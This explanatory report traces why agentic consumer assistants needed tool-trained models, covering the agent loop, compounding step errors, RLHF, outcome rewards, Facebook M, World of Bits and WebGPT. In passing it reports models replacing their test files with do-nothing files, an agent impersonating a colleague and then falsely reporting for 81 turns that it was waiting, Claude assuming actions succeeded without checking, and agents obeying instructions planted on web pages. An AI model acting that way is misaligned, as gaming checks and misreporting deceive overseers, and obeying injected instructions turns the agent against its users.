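# Why AI assistants that act for consumers had to wait for models trained to use tools

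## What an assistant that acts must do, and how models learn to do it

An agentic assistant is an AI product that carries out tasks of several steps for a user, such as booking a trip or clearing an inbox, where an ordinary chatbot only answers. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers call a model at that stage pretrained, and they call the later work of shaping its behaviour post-training. Technology companies have promised such assistants since the mid-2010s, but ones that ordinary people could use began to appear only in the mid-2020s. A common explanation for the delay is that these products had to wait for models that could use other software, and for large collections of human examples, human judgements and graded exercises to train them on.

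Whether that explanation holds depends on what the work demands of a model. A dinner reservation is enough to show most of it.

### One request through the agent loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for four at a restaurant on Friday, around seven, and add it to the calendar. A language model can't do either by itself, because it only produces text. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes the solution as a contract in which the model writes a structured request, other software executes it, and the result goes back to the model. The request is called a tool call. The ordinary code around the model, which passes on the calls and keeps the record, is called the scaffold, though many engineers call it the "harness".

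The scaffold first sends the model the user's words and a description of every available tool. In Anthropic's tutorial *Build a tool-using agent*, the calendar tool's description contains a name, "create_calendar_event", one sentence on what the tool does, and a list of fields. The title, start and end are required, while attendees and recurrence are optional. For the restaurant, we can assume two more tools, one that looks up free tables and one that reserves them. For each tool, the model receives only the description, not the code behind it.

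Its first output is therefore a call to the look-up tool, with the restaurant's name, Friday's date, a party of four and the time 19:00. The model then stops, and the scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model retains nothing between requests. Suppose the restaurant has tables at 18:15 and 20:30. The model can take the earlier table, take the later one or ask the user, and the tool descriptions don't settle which it should do. If it reserves 18:15, the restaurant's system returns a confirmation number, and the model must write a calendar call with 18:15 rather than the 19:00 the user requested. The calendar returns an identifier and the word "created". The model then writes a closing message to the user, and the loop ends because that message contains no further call.

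The loop is simple. Lambert writes it in about a dozen lines of code in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a 2026 lecture from a course on post-training. The hard part is getting the model to put the right things into it. If the model had written the wrong time in the calendar, such as 19:00, the call would still have been well formed and the reply would still have been "created".

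Many restaurants offer no tool that a model can call. The model can instead use their websites as a person does, by looking at screenshots and controlling a virtual mouse and keyboard. This is called computer use. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 actions, including clicking at a given pixel, typing, scrolling and taking a new screenshot. The model can send a short batch of actions, such as clicking on a search box, typing and taking a screenshot. The scaffold runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Otherwise, if the click failed, the text would go into whatever field was active. Computer use works on almost any site that a person can use, without anyone building a connection to it. But a reservation that took two tool calls may take twenty or thirty actions this way, because the model has to get through a cookie notice, a date picker and a form.

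A model also gets worse feedback from clicking than from calling a tool. A failed tool call usually returns an error message, while a click that misses its button returns a screenshot that looks much like the one before. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result, and that it can have trouble with drop-down menus and scrollbars. It also warns that Claude sometimes follows instructions it finds on a web page even when they conflict with the user's.

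### Why twenty steps are harder than one

If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the task needs all $n$ of them, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{task}) = p^n .$$

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.995 | 98% | 90% | 78% |

A model that gets 95 percent of steps right would fail almost two thirds of its twenty-step tasks. To finish 90 percent of them, it would need to get about 99.5 percent of steps right ($0.9^{1/20} \approx 0.995$), or make about one error in two hundred steps.

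*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that, under the same formula, a gain in per-step accuracy that hardly shows on a test of single answers can double the length of the tasks a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, the length of task it completes half the time is $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$, so raising $p$ from 0.98 to 0.99 increases that length from 34 steps to 69. A threshold effect of this kind could make these products seem to arrive suddenly even if the underlying models improved smoothly.

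Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the idea to measured data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). He used results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning. He found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under this assumption, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the tasks an agent can complete 99 percent of the time are only about one seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at that point, completed 59-minute tasks half the time, which implies 99 percent reliability only on tasks of under a minute. Consumers need an assistant that reliably books the right flight,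 so the 99 percent figure is the relevant one for them.

This multiplication gives only a baseline, because it assumes that steps are independent and, most importantly, leaves out recovery from errors. If an agent notices and repairs four of every five errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 0.95 to $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.99$, and its twenty-step success rate rises from 36 to 82 percent, even though its first attempts are no better. Only some errors can be repaired, however. An agent can correct a calendar entry, but it cannot unsend an email, and a non-refundable ticket is hard to return.

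How often agents recover from errors in practice is less clear, but one study examines what happens when they don't. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of systems made of several cooperating agents. The error typically occurred early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to put a question to a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot give a rate of recovery, but it suggests that agents often fail because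 they don't use information they already have.

In direct tests, agents have done both better and worse than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that call web services on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 percent of the subtasks when they were given one at a time, which predicts a pass rate of about 35 percent for a chain of 20, but the actual rate was 72.7 percent. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which counts only the final subtask and the earlier ones it relies on; successful runs of the longest chains made a median of 14 calls. The rest may arise because a model that handles the early parts of a particular simulated service tends to handle the later parts too, so failures cluster rather than occurring independently.

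However, a longer task can make each step harder. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) ran four experiments that gave two open models the same task at two lengths. In each, doubling the number of steps lowered average accuracy on the first steps, which were identical in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of studies of agent failure, finds that agents that get most individual tool calls right still often fail the overall task.

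Ord has since changed his mind about the constant risk, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he concludes that the risk probably falls as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao shows mathematically that success rates by task length cannot establish this. If some tasks are easy and others nearly hopeless, the risk averaged across tasks appears to fall even when it is constant within each task. The formula therefore helps explain why per-step reliability matters so much, but it is a poor way to predict the exact success rate of any given product.

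Engineering, as well as training, can raise that reliability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into the smallest possible pieces, so that a model handles one at a time and makes fewer errors. The method assumes that somebody has already defined the steps, but for the restaurant, working them out is a large part of the job.

### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

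A demonstration is the full record of a person doing the task, with everything the person saw and did. Such a record of one attempt, whether by a person or a model, is a trajectory. Training on demonstrations is imitation. At each step $t$ the developer has the history so far, $h_t$, and the person's action, $a_t$, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that action more probable, by minimising

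$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to the action. This teaches the format of a call and the usual order of events quickly. It teaches recovery badly, since a careful person who books the right table never shows what to do after booking the wrong one. Trajectories do not have to come from people, either. Anthropic's documentation states that the company optimised Claude on "thousands of successful trajectories" with its standard tools, and leaves open who or what produced them.

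Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and the method that made chatbots pleasant to use relies on this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training its pretrained model GPT-3 to follow instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers for a training set of some 13,000 prompts. They then ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Each ranking breaks down into preference comparisons, which are judgements that one output is better than another.

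From the comparisons OpenAI trained a reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical device for turning paired contests into a ranking:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

If two answers have equal scores, people should prefer each half the time. If one leads by one point, people should prefer it about 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88 percent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these percentages. Fitting the reward model means minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over all the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ is the other.

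The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changed the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model favours answers to which the starting model, the one trained on demonstrations, gave low probability, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Without it, the model can drift towards strange answers that score well only because the reward model was not trained on anything like them. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It worked so well for chat that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

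Unlike the reservation, each episode of InstructGPT's training ended after one prompt and one answer, so nothing the model wrote changed what it had to deal with next. OpenAI had already used demonstrations and comparisons beyond that setting to train WebGPT, a slightly earlier model that browsed the web.

### Learning from results

For many tasks a developer can skip the question of which attempt people like better and check whether the attempt worked. This is an outcome reward, a score for completing the task, which a program, a person or another model can give. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used about the simplest one possible to teach models to use a search engine. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer exactly, and otherwise 0:

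$$r(x,y) = \mathrm{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}}).$$

The rest of the objective resembles RLHF's, including the drift penalty, but it uses no learned reward model. The models also saw no demonstrations of searching, so they had to learn on their own when to search and what to search for. On seven sets of questions, the larger model scored 41 percent higher, and the smaller 20 percent higher, than with various methods that supply a model with retrieved passages.

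A model's answer to a question is easy to grade when the correct answer is known, but a model learning to make restaurant reservations also needs somewhere to practice. Practicing on real restaurants could flood them with unwanted bookings, so developers build practice environments, which are simulated websites, apps or computers where a model attempts graded tasks. Lambert calls these environments the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on agents and cites TMax, an open project that generated about 14,600 of them for command-line tasks. The checks need as much care as the simulations. In some TMax attempts, the model replaced the files that tested its work with files that did nothing.

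An outcome reward also arrives only once, at the end, and applies to every step before it. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model try the same task several times and compares each result with the group's average. If two of eight reservation attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, before any rescaling. As *My FAULT* (2026) notes, every step of an attempt gets the same credit. If an attempt finds the right restaurant, reserves a sensible time and then writes the wrong date in the calendar, GRPO penalizes all three steps equally. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes how this discourages useful exploration in failed attempts and reinforces pointless repetition in successful ones.

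Over enough attempts, training does tend to penalize the right step, because good searches also appear in successful attempts and the wrong date does not. But long attempts take a lot of computation, and Lambert estimates that trajectories run from a hundred thousand to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for one reward. A person who picks the better of two complete trajectories gives no more detail about individual steps than the program does. TRIAGE has a judge label each stretch of a trajectory as progress, exploration, wasted motion or regression, and it outperformed plain GRPO on tests that included simulated shopping. Some developers have instead collected human preferences on single actions.

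A trajectory also contains text that the model did not write, such as the list of free tables from the restaurant and the confirmation number from its booking system. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in a trajectory, and if it included those, it would push the model towards producing confirmation numbers itself. Developers therefore mask tool results by multiplying each token's contribution to the training loss by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 if it came from outside. The model still reads the results and bases its next action on them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that getting the mask wrong "quietly poisons everything", though the one direct measurement here found a smaller effect. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a small model trained to search averaged 36.07 on question-answering tests with the mask and 34.53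 without it, and training was less stable without it.

### The claim, in two strengths

In this report, the wait for agentic assistants ends when they become viable, meaning that they complete enough everyday tasks, with few enough serious mistakes and little enough supervision, that ordinary users keep using them. These conditions conflict. An assistant that asks for approval before every click will make few serious mistakes, but supervising it takes so much effort that the user might as well do the booking. The success rate an assistant needs also depends on the task, because booking the wrong flight does more harm than playing the wrong playlist.

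Benchmark scores are only indirect evidence of whether a product is viable, and the usual kind can make models look better than they are. Wan and colleagues tested 19 models, running every task five times. The models all passed between 85 and 92 percent of tasks when one success in five attempts was enough, but their scores ranged from 42 to 86 percent when all five attempts had to succeed. The stricter count matters more to a user who has given an assistant a credit card. Better evidence of viability is whether people kept using a product, and whether its maker extended or withdrew it.

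Soon after Anthropic first released computer use in 2024, Andrew Ng of DeepLearning.AI wrote in a letter, *From Optimizing for People to Optimizing for Machines*, that developers had tuned models mainly to answer people's questions and were now increasingly tuning them to call tools and work inside agents. He expected large gains from the change. Programmers had already been getting function calls out of models, he recalled, with elaborate prompts and code that picked the calls out of the text, but this was less reliable. According to TechTalks' *The evolution of LLM tool-use from API calls to agentic applications*, developers mostly used supervised training on examples of calls in 2023 and 2024, then shifted towards reinforcement learning in 2025.

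The strict claim is that human preference data was indispensable, so that viable agentic assistants would not have existed without comparisons like those used for InstructGPT. Lambert gives this some support in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he calls preference data the engine of RLHF and hard to replace. In his lecture on tool use, however, he says preference tuning "still works, but is less popular today", and that most activity is in reinforcement learning with feedback from environments. Search-R1 also counts against the strict claim, as does Toolformer, a 2023 model that learned to call a calculator, a calendar and search engines from calls it had inserted into text itself, with no human demonstrations of tool use. But both models only looked up or worked out answers. Whether 18:15 is an acceptable answer to "around seven" depends on what people want, which an exact-match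 program can't judge. If preference data was indispensable anywhere, it was probably for judgements like that one.

The loose form of the claim holds only that models needed some large collection of demonstrations, judgements or graded tasks, and that its exact make-up mattered less. Search-R1 fits this, because its training relied on thousands of questions with reference answers, but so does almost anything else. Practically every commercial model since InstructGPT has had some post-training, and models, data, practice environments and connections to other services all improved in the same few years, so a product's success after such training proves little. The informative cases are those in which one ingredient was present and another missing. A viable assistant built on a model with no substantial training in how to act would refute the loose form. An assistant with a capable, well-trained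 model that people still did not keep using would show that assistants also had to wait for something else.

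## Facebook M and World of Bits, where data came before capable models

In August 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, Facebook began testing an assistant called M inside its Messenger app. M bought cinema tickets, booked flights and disputed cable bills for users who typed their requests in ordinary English. Human workers did most of these tasks, and Facebook planned to record what they did and train software on the recordings until the software could take over.

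Two years later, researchers from OpenAI and Stanford released World of Bits, a set of browser tasks for training AI agents. Both projects had human demonstrations and learning algorithms, but neither had a pretrained model that understood language and web pages. If the main obstacle had been a lack of data, at least one of them should have got much further.

### How M worked

The software first drafted a reply to each message. A contractor, whom Facebook called a trainer, then read the draft and either passed it on or wrote a better one, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*. Trainers also did research and made phone calls. Alex Lebrun, who ran the AI team behind M, told Wired, "Everything the trainers do, we record every step," as quoted in Quartz's *Facebook contractors are helping train a computer to do their jobs*.

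In today's terms, these recordings were demonstrations. The corrections came close to preference comparisons as well, because whenever a trainer replaced a draft, Facebook had two replies to the same message and knew which one a person thought better. (Meta, as Facebook now calls itself, later went back to recording people at work, this time its own employees.)

Few people could use M. Quartz reported a few hundred users in San Francisco in the first months. By the end, M had about 2,000 users in California according to Social Media Today, or a few thousand according to other reports. Users asked for restaurant tables, plane tickets and lower utility bills, and also tested how far M would go. Alex Kantrowitz, a BuzzFeed reporter, had it draw pictures and send parrots to a rival news organisation. When he wanted somebody dressed as a Minion to visit a colleague, M offered to hire a worker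 through TaskRabbit at $150 an hour, he wrote in BuzzFeed News' *Using Parrots To Pull The Curtain Back On Facebook's M*. But M couldn't call an Uber when he asked, even with people helping it, Fortune (2015) reported.

It is hard to establish how much of this work the software took over, because Facebook seems never to have published a figure. In November 2015 David Marcus, who ran Messenger, said the software had learned within six weeks to suggest good replies for most of a flower order, though trainers still checked them. Accounts from 2017 describe people stepping in only when the software failed, which implies it handled some messages alone. MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* cited a report that bots completed 30 percent of requests without a human, but that figure covers chatbots on Messenger as a group, so it is weak evidence about M.

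According to The Information's *Behind Facebook's Messenger Missteps*, which relied on a person with knowledge of the planning, Facebook's AI researchers first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of queries before it could book a restaurant without human help. The estimate later rose to many millions. If 2,000 users had each booked one table a week, M would have collected about 104,000 bookings a year, so even five million would have taken about 48 years.

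### What the trainers cost, and why Facebook closed M

There is no public figure for the cost of a request either, and the nearest evidence is M's staffing. According to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*, M relied on a few dozen trainers in 2015, when it had a few hundred users, or roughly one trainer for every ten users. People trying out a free novelty probably made more requests than ordinary users would, so each trainer might have been able to serve more users over time. But at the 2015 ratio, the 700 million people on Messenger would have needed about 70 million trainers. Even if software had taken over 99 percent of the work, M would still have needed 700,000, whereas Marcus expected to employ thousands.

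On 8 January 2018 Facebook announced that M would close on 19 January. It told CNNMoney, for *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018), that it had launched the project "to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant" and had learned a lot. The statement did not mention cost or the software's performance. The Register, in *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018), thought it obvious that a service with human staff behind it could not grow beyond its small test. BuzzFeed News also pointed to changed priorities. Facebook was under pressure over fake news and violent content, and was adding 4,000 moderators to its existing 3,500.

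Facebook's researchers had been more open about the technical problem the year before. In *The long game towards understanding dialog*, Lebrun, Bottou and Baroni (2017) wrote that most dialogue systems still ran on scripts. Machine learning might work out what the user meant, but if/then rules generally decided what the system did next. They expected natural conversation to require "a number of research breakthroughs". At about the same time, Laurent Landowski, who led M, told MIT Technology Review that the team sometimes guessed three years, or five. He added what turned out to be the closest guess: "But maybe it's 10 years or more" (quoted in Big Medium's *Facebook's Perfect, Impossible Chatbot*).

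### World of Bits

Video games had let reinforcement learning agents practise endlessly and get a score each time. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) set out to create a similar training environment for the web. Their agents used a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, so this was an early form of computer use.

The simplest tasks, called MiniWoB, were small artificial web pages. Each came with a short instruction, such as to click a named button or choose a date, and a program that scored the result. For more realistic tasks, crowdworkers wrote questions that somebody could answer on real websites, then demonstrated how to answer them. Real websites change, which makes it hard to compare one attempt with the next, so the researchers saved the traffic between browser and website and used it to build an offline copy. This made the tasks repeatable but less realistic,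 because the copy could only return pages that somebody had already requested.

The researchers trained their agents by having them imitate the demonstrations (behavioural cloning) and by reinforcement learning. The agents started from scratch, so they could learn about language and websites only from the tasks themselves. They learned to complete a range of tasks, but Shi and colleagues concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". The Decoder quotes that conclusion in *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, an article on ChatGPT agent, a later product whose developers trace it back to World of Bits.

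Part of the gap came from how rarely an untrained agent succeeds at anything. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, a follow-up that shares two authors with World of Bits, point out that learning stagnates when an agent cannot find a successful sequence of actions, a notable problem in tasks such as booking flights or replying to emails. Suppose a booking takes ten correct actions in a row, and the page offers 20 possible actions at each step. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability

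$$\left(\tfrac{1}{20}\right)^{10} \approx 10^{-13},$$

or about once in ten trillion attempts. Until then every attempt scores zero, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. An agent that already picks the right action half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and one that picks it 80 percent of the time succeeds about once in nine. The same algorithm is therefore useless or practical depending on what the agent can do before training begins.

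Demonstrations can provide some of that head start. Liu and colleagues turned each one into a rough outline, such as clicking on a text box and then typing, and had the agent explore only actions that fitted it. This narrowed the search, but an outline for one kind of form is of limited help on a website that works differently.

### What a pretrained model would have changed

An agent trained from scratch has to learn what words mean from the same few examples that teach it how to book a flight. If the user writes "leaving on Friday" and the form has a field labelled "Depart", the agent has no basis for connecting the two unless a demonstration linked them. A pretrained model has seen both words in many contexts before it sees a booking.

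M had this problem with every new type of errand. Marcus described automation as proceeding "vertical after vertical", with flowers first and perhaps car rental later, and said that each might take another 10,000, 50,000 or a million requests. OpenAI later needed much less data for InstructGPT, which learned to follow many kinds of written instructions from human work on fewer than 50,000 prompts. Facebook's researchers had first thought M would need about that much data for restaurants alone. InstructGPT only wrote answers and never had to reserve anything, but the comparison still suggests that the amount of human data a task requires depends heavily on the model that learns from it. Facebook's first estimate may have been reasonable for a kind of model that nobody had yet built.

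M and World of Bits are therefore good evidence that demonstrations, human corrections and a learning algorithm were not enough. They are much weaker evidence about whether such data was necessary, since nobody at the time could try a capable model without it. They also don't show that pretraining was the only thing missing. One of ChatGPT agent's developers guesses that OpenAI's training now uses about 100,000 times as much computation as in 2017, and some of the improvement since then must come from that.

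The small tasks also provide a direct counterexample. In 2019 *Learning to Navigate the Web* described QWeb, an agent that reached a 100 percent success rate on several difficult World of Bits environments without any human demonstrations. It trained on simpler, synthetic instructions generated by another part of the system. The tests included forms with up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions. So reinforcement learning could master a web page without a large pretrained model, provided that the agent could practise on pages of that type. But even 14 million form-filling instructions vary much less than the websites a few thousand users might need in a week, and M's users also made requests that went beyond websites.

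### Cost and open-endedness

Cost is the simplest rival explanation for M's failure, but it explains why Facebook closed M better than why Facebook failed to automate it. M was expensive because the software had not learned to replace the human trainers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet M, Facebook’s new personal assistant* noted at the launch that human staff made M much costlier to run than Siri or Cortana, and that the costs could rise sharply as more people joined. The expense is probably a large part of why Facebook kept the test so small, and it may be why the company stopped when it did.

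However, cost did limit the data. With ten times as many trainers, Facebook could have recorded more bookings from more users, and it might eventually have reached the many millions it thought it needed for restaurants. It would then have had to spend much of that money again for flights, flowers and cable bills. A company willing to spend without limit might have built a decent assistant this way, one kind of errand at a time, so the lack of a pretrained model made M impractical rather than strictly impossible.

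Others thought M tried to do too much. In late 2015, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, correctly predicted that M's software would still not match a real concierge a year later, because the requests were too complex and open-ended. He did consider flower orders plausible. But booking a restaurant is one of a concierge's narrower tasks, and the estimate for that task rose from tens of thousands of queries to many millions.

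In April 2017 Facebook also gave Messenger users across the United States a narrower, purely automated version of M, as Opus Research's *The New M* (2017) reported. If a friend asked "Where are you?", M suggested sharing a location, and it offered ready-made replies to other messages. Facebook said it was very pleased with these suggestions and kept them after it closed the concierge. Companies that built bots for Messenger had a similar experience, according to The Register's *Confirmed* (2017). Facebook had scaled back its emphasis on AI after a high failure rate, and Syd Lawrence, whose company sold such bots, said they could be really useful but were "certainly not AI". Narrowing the task produced software that worked, but M was no longer an agentic assistant, since a prompt to share a location leaves the user to do the rest.

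Because M accepted open-ended requests, it depended on outside businesses in ways that a better model would not have changed. Somebody had to have the parrots and deliver them, and M could reach some businesses only by phone. Marcus hoped that florists and other sellers would one day connect their ordering systems to M directly, but in 2015 this was only a possibility. M's trainers could certainly understand Kantrowitz's failed Uber request, so the obstacle was more likely a missing connection to Uber, or a rule against using it, than a lack of intelligence.

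## How WebGPT learned to browse from demonstrations and preferences

In 2021, OpenAI taught GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. This combined human data with a model that already understood language, which neither M nor World of Bits could do. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used demonstrations, preference comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning, the same methods OpenAI would soon apply to InstructGPT. WebGPT seems to have been the first language model to learn to use a tool through the full RLHF process, and Lambert places it before Toolformer in his timeline of tool use.

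WebGPT only answered questions, so it wasn't an agentic assistant. But a single answer could take dozens of searches, clicks and scrolls, and OpenAI had to train the model to choose them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

### A browser made of text

GPT-3 could read only text, so its browser had no images or mouse. At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its earlier actions. It had no other memory of those actions. It then had to write one command, which could search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, scroll, go back, quote a passage or stop. The browser ignored any other command but still counted it towards the limit of 100 actions.

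Whenever the model quoted a passage, the browser saved it with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved quotes, and used them to write an answer with numbered citations. OpenAI removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the model couldn't copy answers from those sites.

### What the demonstrations taught

GPT-3 did not know the browser's commands, so contractors had to show it how to use them. They worked in a graphical version of the browser that displayed nearly the same information as the model's text version and allowed nearly the same actions. This similarity mattered because if the contractors had chosen links by looking at photographs, the model would have had to imitate their choices without seeing what they were based on.

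OpenAI collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, or roughly 1,550 hours in total. It then trained three sizes of GPT-3, with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, to predict the command the demonstrator issued at each step.

Imitation alone produced a useful browsing model. A version of GPT-3 trained to answer trivia questions got 58.7 percent of them right on its own, and 69.5 percent when it could read the largest imitation model's answers. Only 143 of the demonstrations used questions from that trivia collection. WebGPT is more comparable to M than InstructGPT is, because it had to act over many steps, although looking things up is easier than booking a table. Nakano and colleagues credit pretraining for much of WebGPT's success, since GPT-3 could already understand a page and combine information from several sources.

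### One comparison, from the labeller's side

Nakano and colleagues did not expect imitation to make the model much better than the people it copied, so they had models write pairs of answers to the same question and asked contractors which was better. They collected 21,548 of these comparisons, each of which took about ten minutes.

One question, drawn at random from the test set, was why people decided that certain words were "bad". The largest model answered that each word has its own history, but that bad words tend to concern things people avoid discussing in public, or to insult a group. A human demonstrator's answer began with courts and obscenity law, but was mostly about the history of two slurs. OpenAI tested its models against demonstrators with the same procedure that it used to collect training comparisons, so this pair of answers illustrates both the tests and the training comparisons.

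The labeller would see the question, both answers and the passages each quoted. In the full procedure, the labeller would take each answer in turn, rate how trustworthy its sources were, then mark how well they supported each claim and whether the claim was relevant. The labeller would then compare the answers on several qualities and rate them overall on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". OpenAI told labellers to consider unsupported claims first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question. A labeller could reasonably prefer the model's answer here, because the demonstrator's hardly explains why words become taboo.

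Labellers only checked whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim. This was quicker than researching the facts themselves, but a supported claim can still be false. For example, the demonstrator's answer repeats a Dictionary.com statement that certain racist comparisons go back "hundreds of centuries", which would mean tens of thousands of years. A labeller following the rules might well have marked that as supported.

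Training used only the overall verdict, reduced to better, worse or equal. OpenAI tried having the reward model predict some of the detailed annotations too, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The verdicts were also noisy, as two labellers agreed only 73 percent of the time.

If the labeller preferred the model's answer, the training record would contain the question, the quotes, the two answers and a positive score for the model's answer. It would not show what the model had typed into Bing, how many pages it had opened or whether it had scrolled past a better source. The model saved five quotes from three websites, but its answer cites only two of the quotes, both from a Vermont Public Radio page. The answer cites nothing from the other two sites, a University of Virginia news page and the website of the language-learning company Babbel. A single score for the answer does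 not distinguish the visits to those sites from the one that supplied its content.

### Two ways to use the reward model

OpenAI trained its final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation. Each model takes the question, the answer and the quotes as input, and its scores work like those of InstructGPT's reward model.

In reinforcement learning, the model browsed and answered, and the reward model scored the finished answer. Training used the same kind of drift penalty as InstructGPT's. PPO, the training algorithm, also trains a second network to predict the final score at each step. A search that raises the prediction can then receive more credit than one that lowers it, but the second network must learn from final scores too.

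Nakano and colleagues found that differences in how the model wrote its answers explained slightly more of the variation in scores than differences in how it browsed, even though browsing took many more steps. So after each browsing session they had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotes, which made training about twice as efficient and meant that much of WebGPT's reinforcement learning was practice in writing rather than searching.

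The alternative, best-of-$n$ selection, needs no further training. The imitation model attempts the same question $n$ times, the reward model scores every answer, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. OpenAI tried 4, 16 and 64 attempts. With 64, the model could try many different searches, and the reward model could score the answers after all the searches were finished.

Best-of-$n$ also changes the model's behaviour less than one might expect. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also the basis of RLHF's drift penalty. Rank all possible attempts from worst to best on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1. The best of $n$ random attempts then has density $n u^{n-1}$, and its divergence from a single random attempt is

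$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} .$$

For $n = 64$ this is about 3.2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that the divergence grows so slowly that it would take about 60,000 attempts to reach 10 nats, a level that reinforcement learning often reaches. WebGPT's largest reinforcement-learning model was about 12 nats from the imitation model when OpenAI stopped training it. Best-of-64 stayed much closer to the imitation model, and people preferred its answers.

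### What helped, and how good the answers were

| 175-billion-parameter model | Compared with | Judges preferred the model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation alone | 58% |
| Best-of-64 | Imitation alone | 68% |
| Best-of-64 | Human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 | Top-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone, so Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their main evaluations. They suggest that this was partly because both methods optimized against the same imperfect reward model, and partly because reinforcement learning made the model's attempts less varied, which gave best-of-64 less to choose from. They also point to their careful tuning of the imitation model, which removed much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage. The best version of WebGPT, often cited as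 an early success of RLHF, therefore used human preferences only to select answers, without training the model that wrote them on those preferences.

Collecting preferences was probably a cheaper way to improve WebGPT than recording more demonstrations. The 68 percent preference for best-of-64 answers corresponds to a lead of about 0.75 points on the reward scale, while doubling the number of demonstrations raised the score by only about 0.13. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have needed nearly six doublings, or around 350,000 demonstrations, to match that lead. Recording them would have taken about 86,000 hours, compared with about 3,600 hours for the comparisons. However, this estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and best-of-64 also requires 64 times as much computation for every question.

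Nakano and colleagues argue that human feedback was essential to beating the demonstrators, since pure imitation should not win more than half the time. The other figures support this, implying that the imitation model alone would have beaten the demonstrators only about 37 percent of the time, if the reward scale holds across all three comparisons. The model that beat them, though, had the advantage of 64 attempts at each question, while the demonstrator had one.

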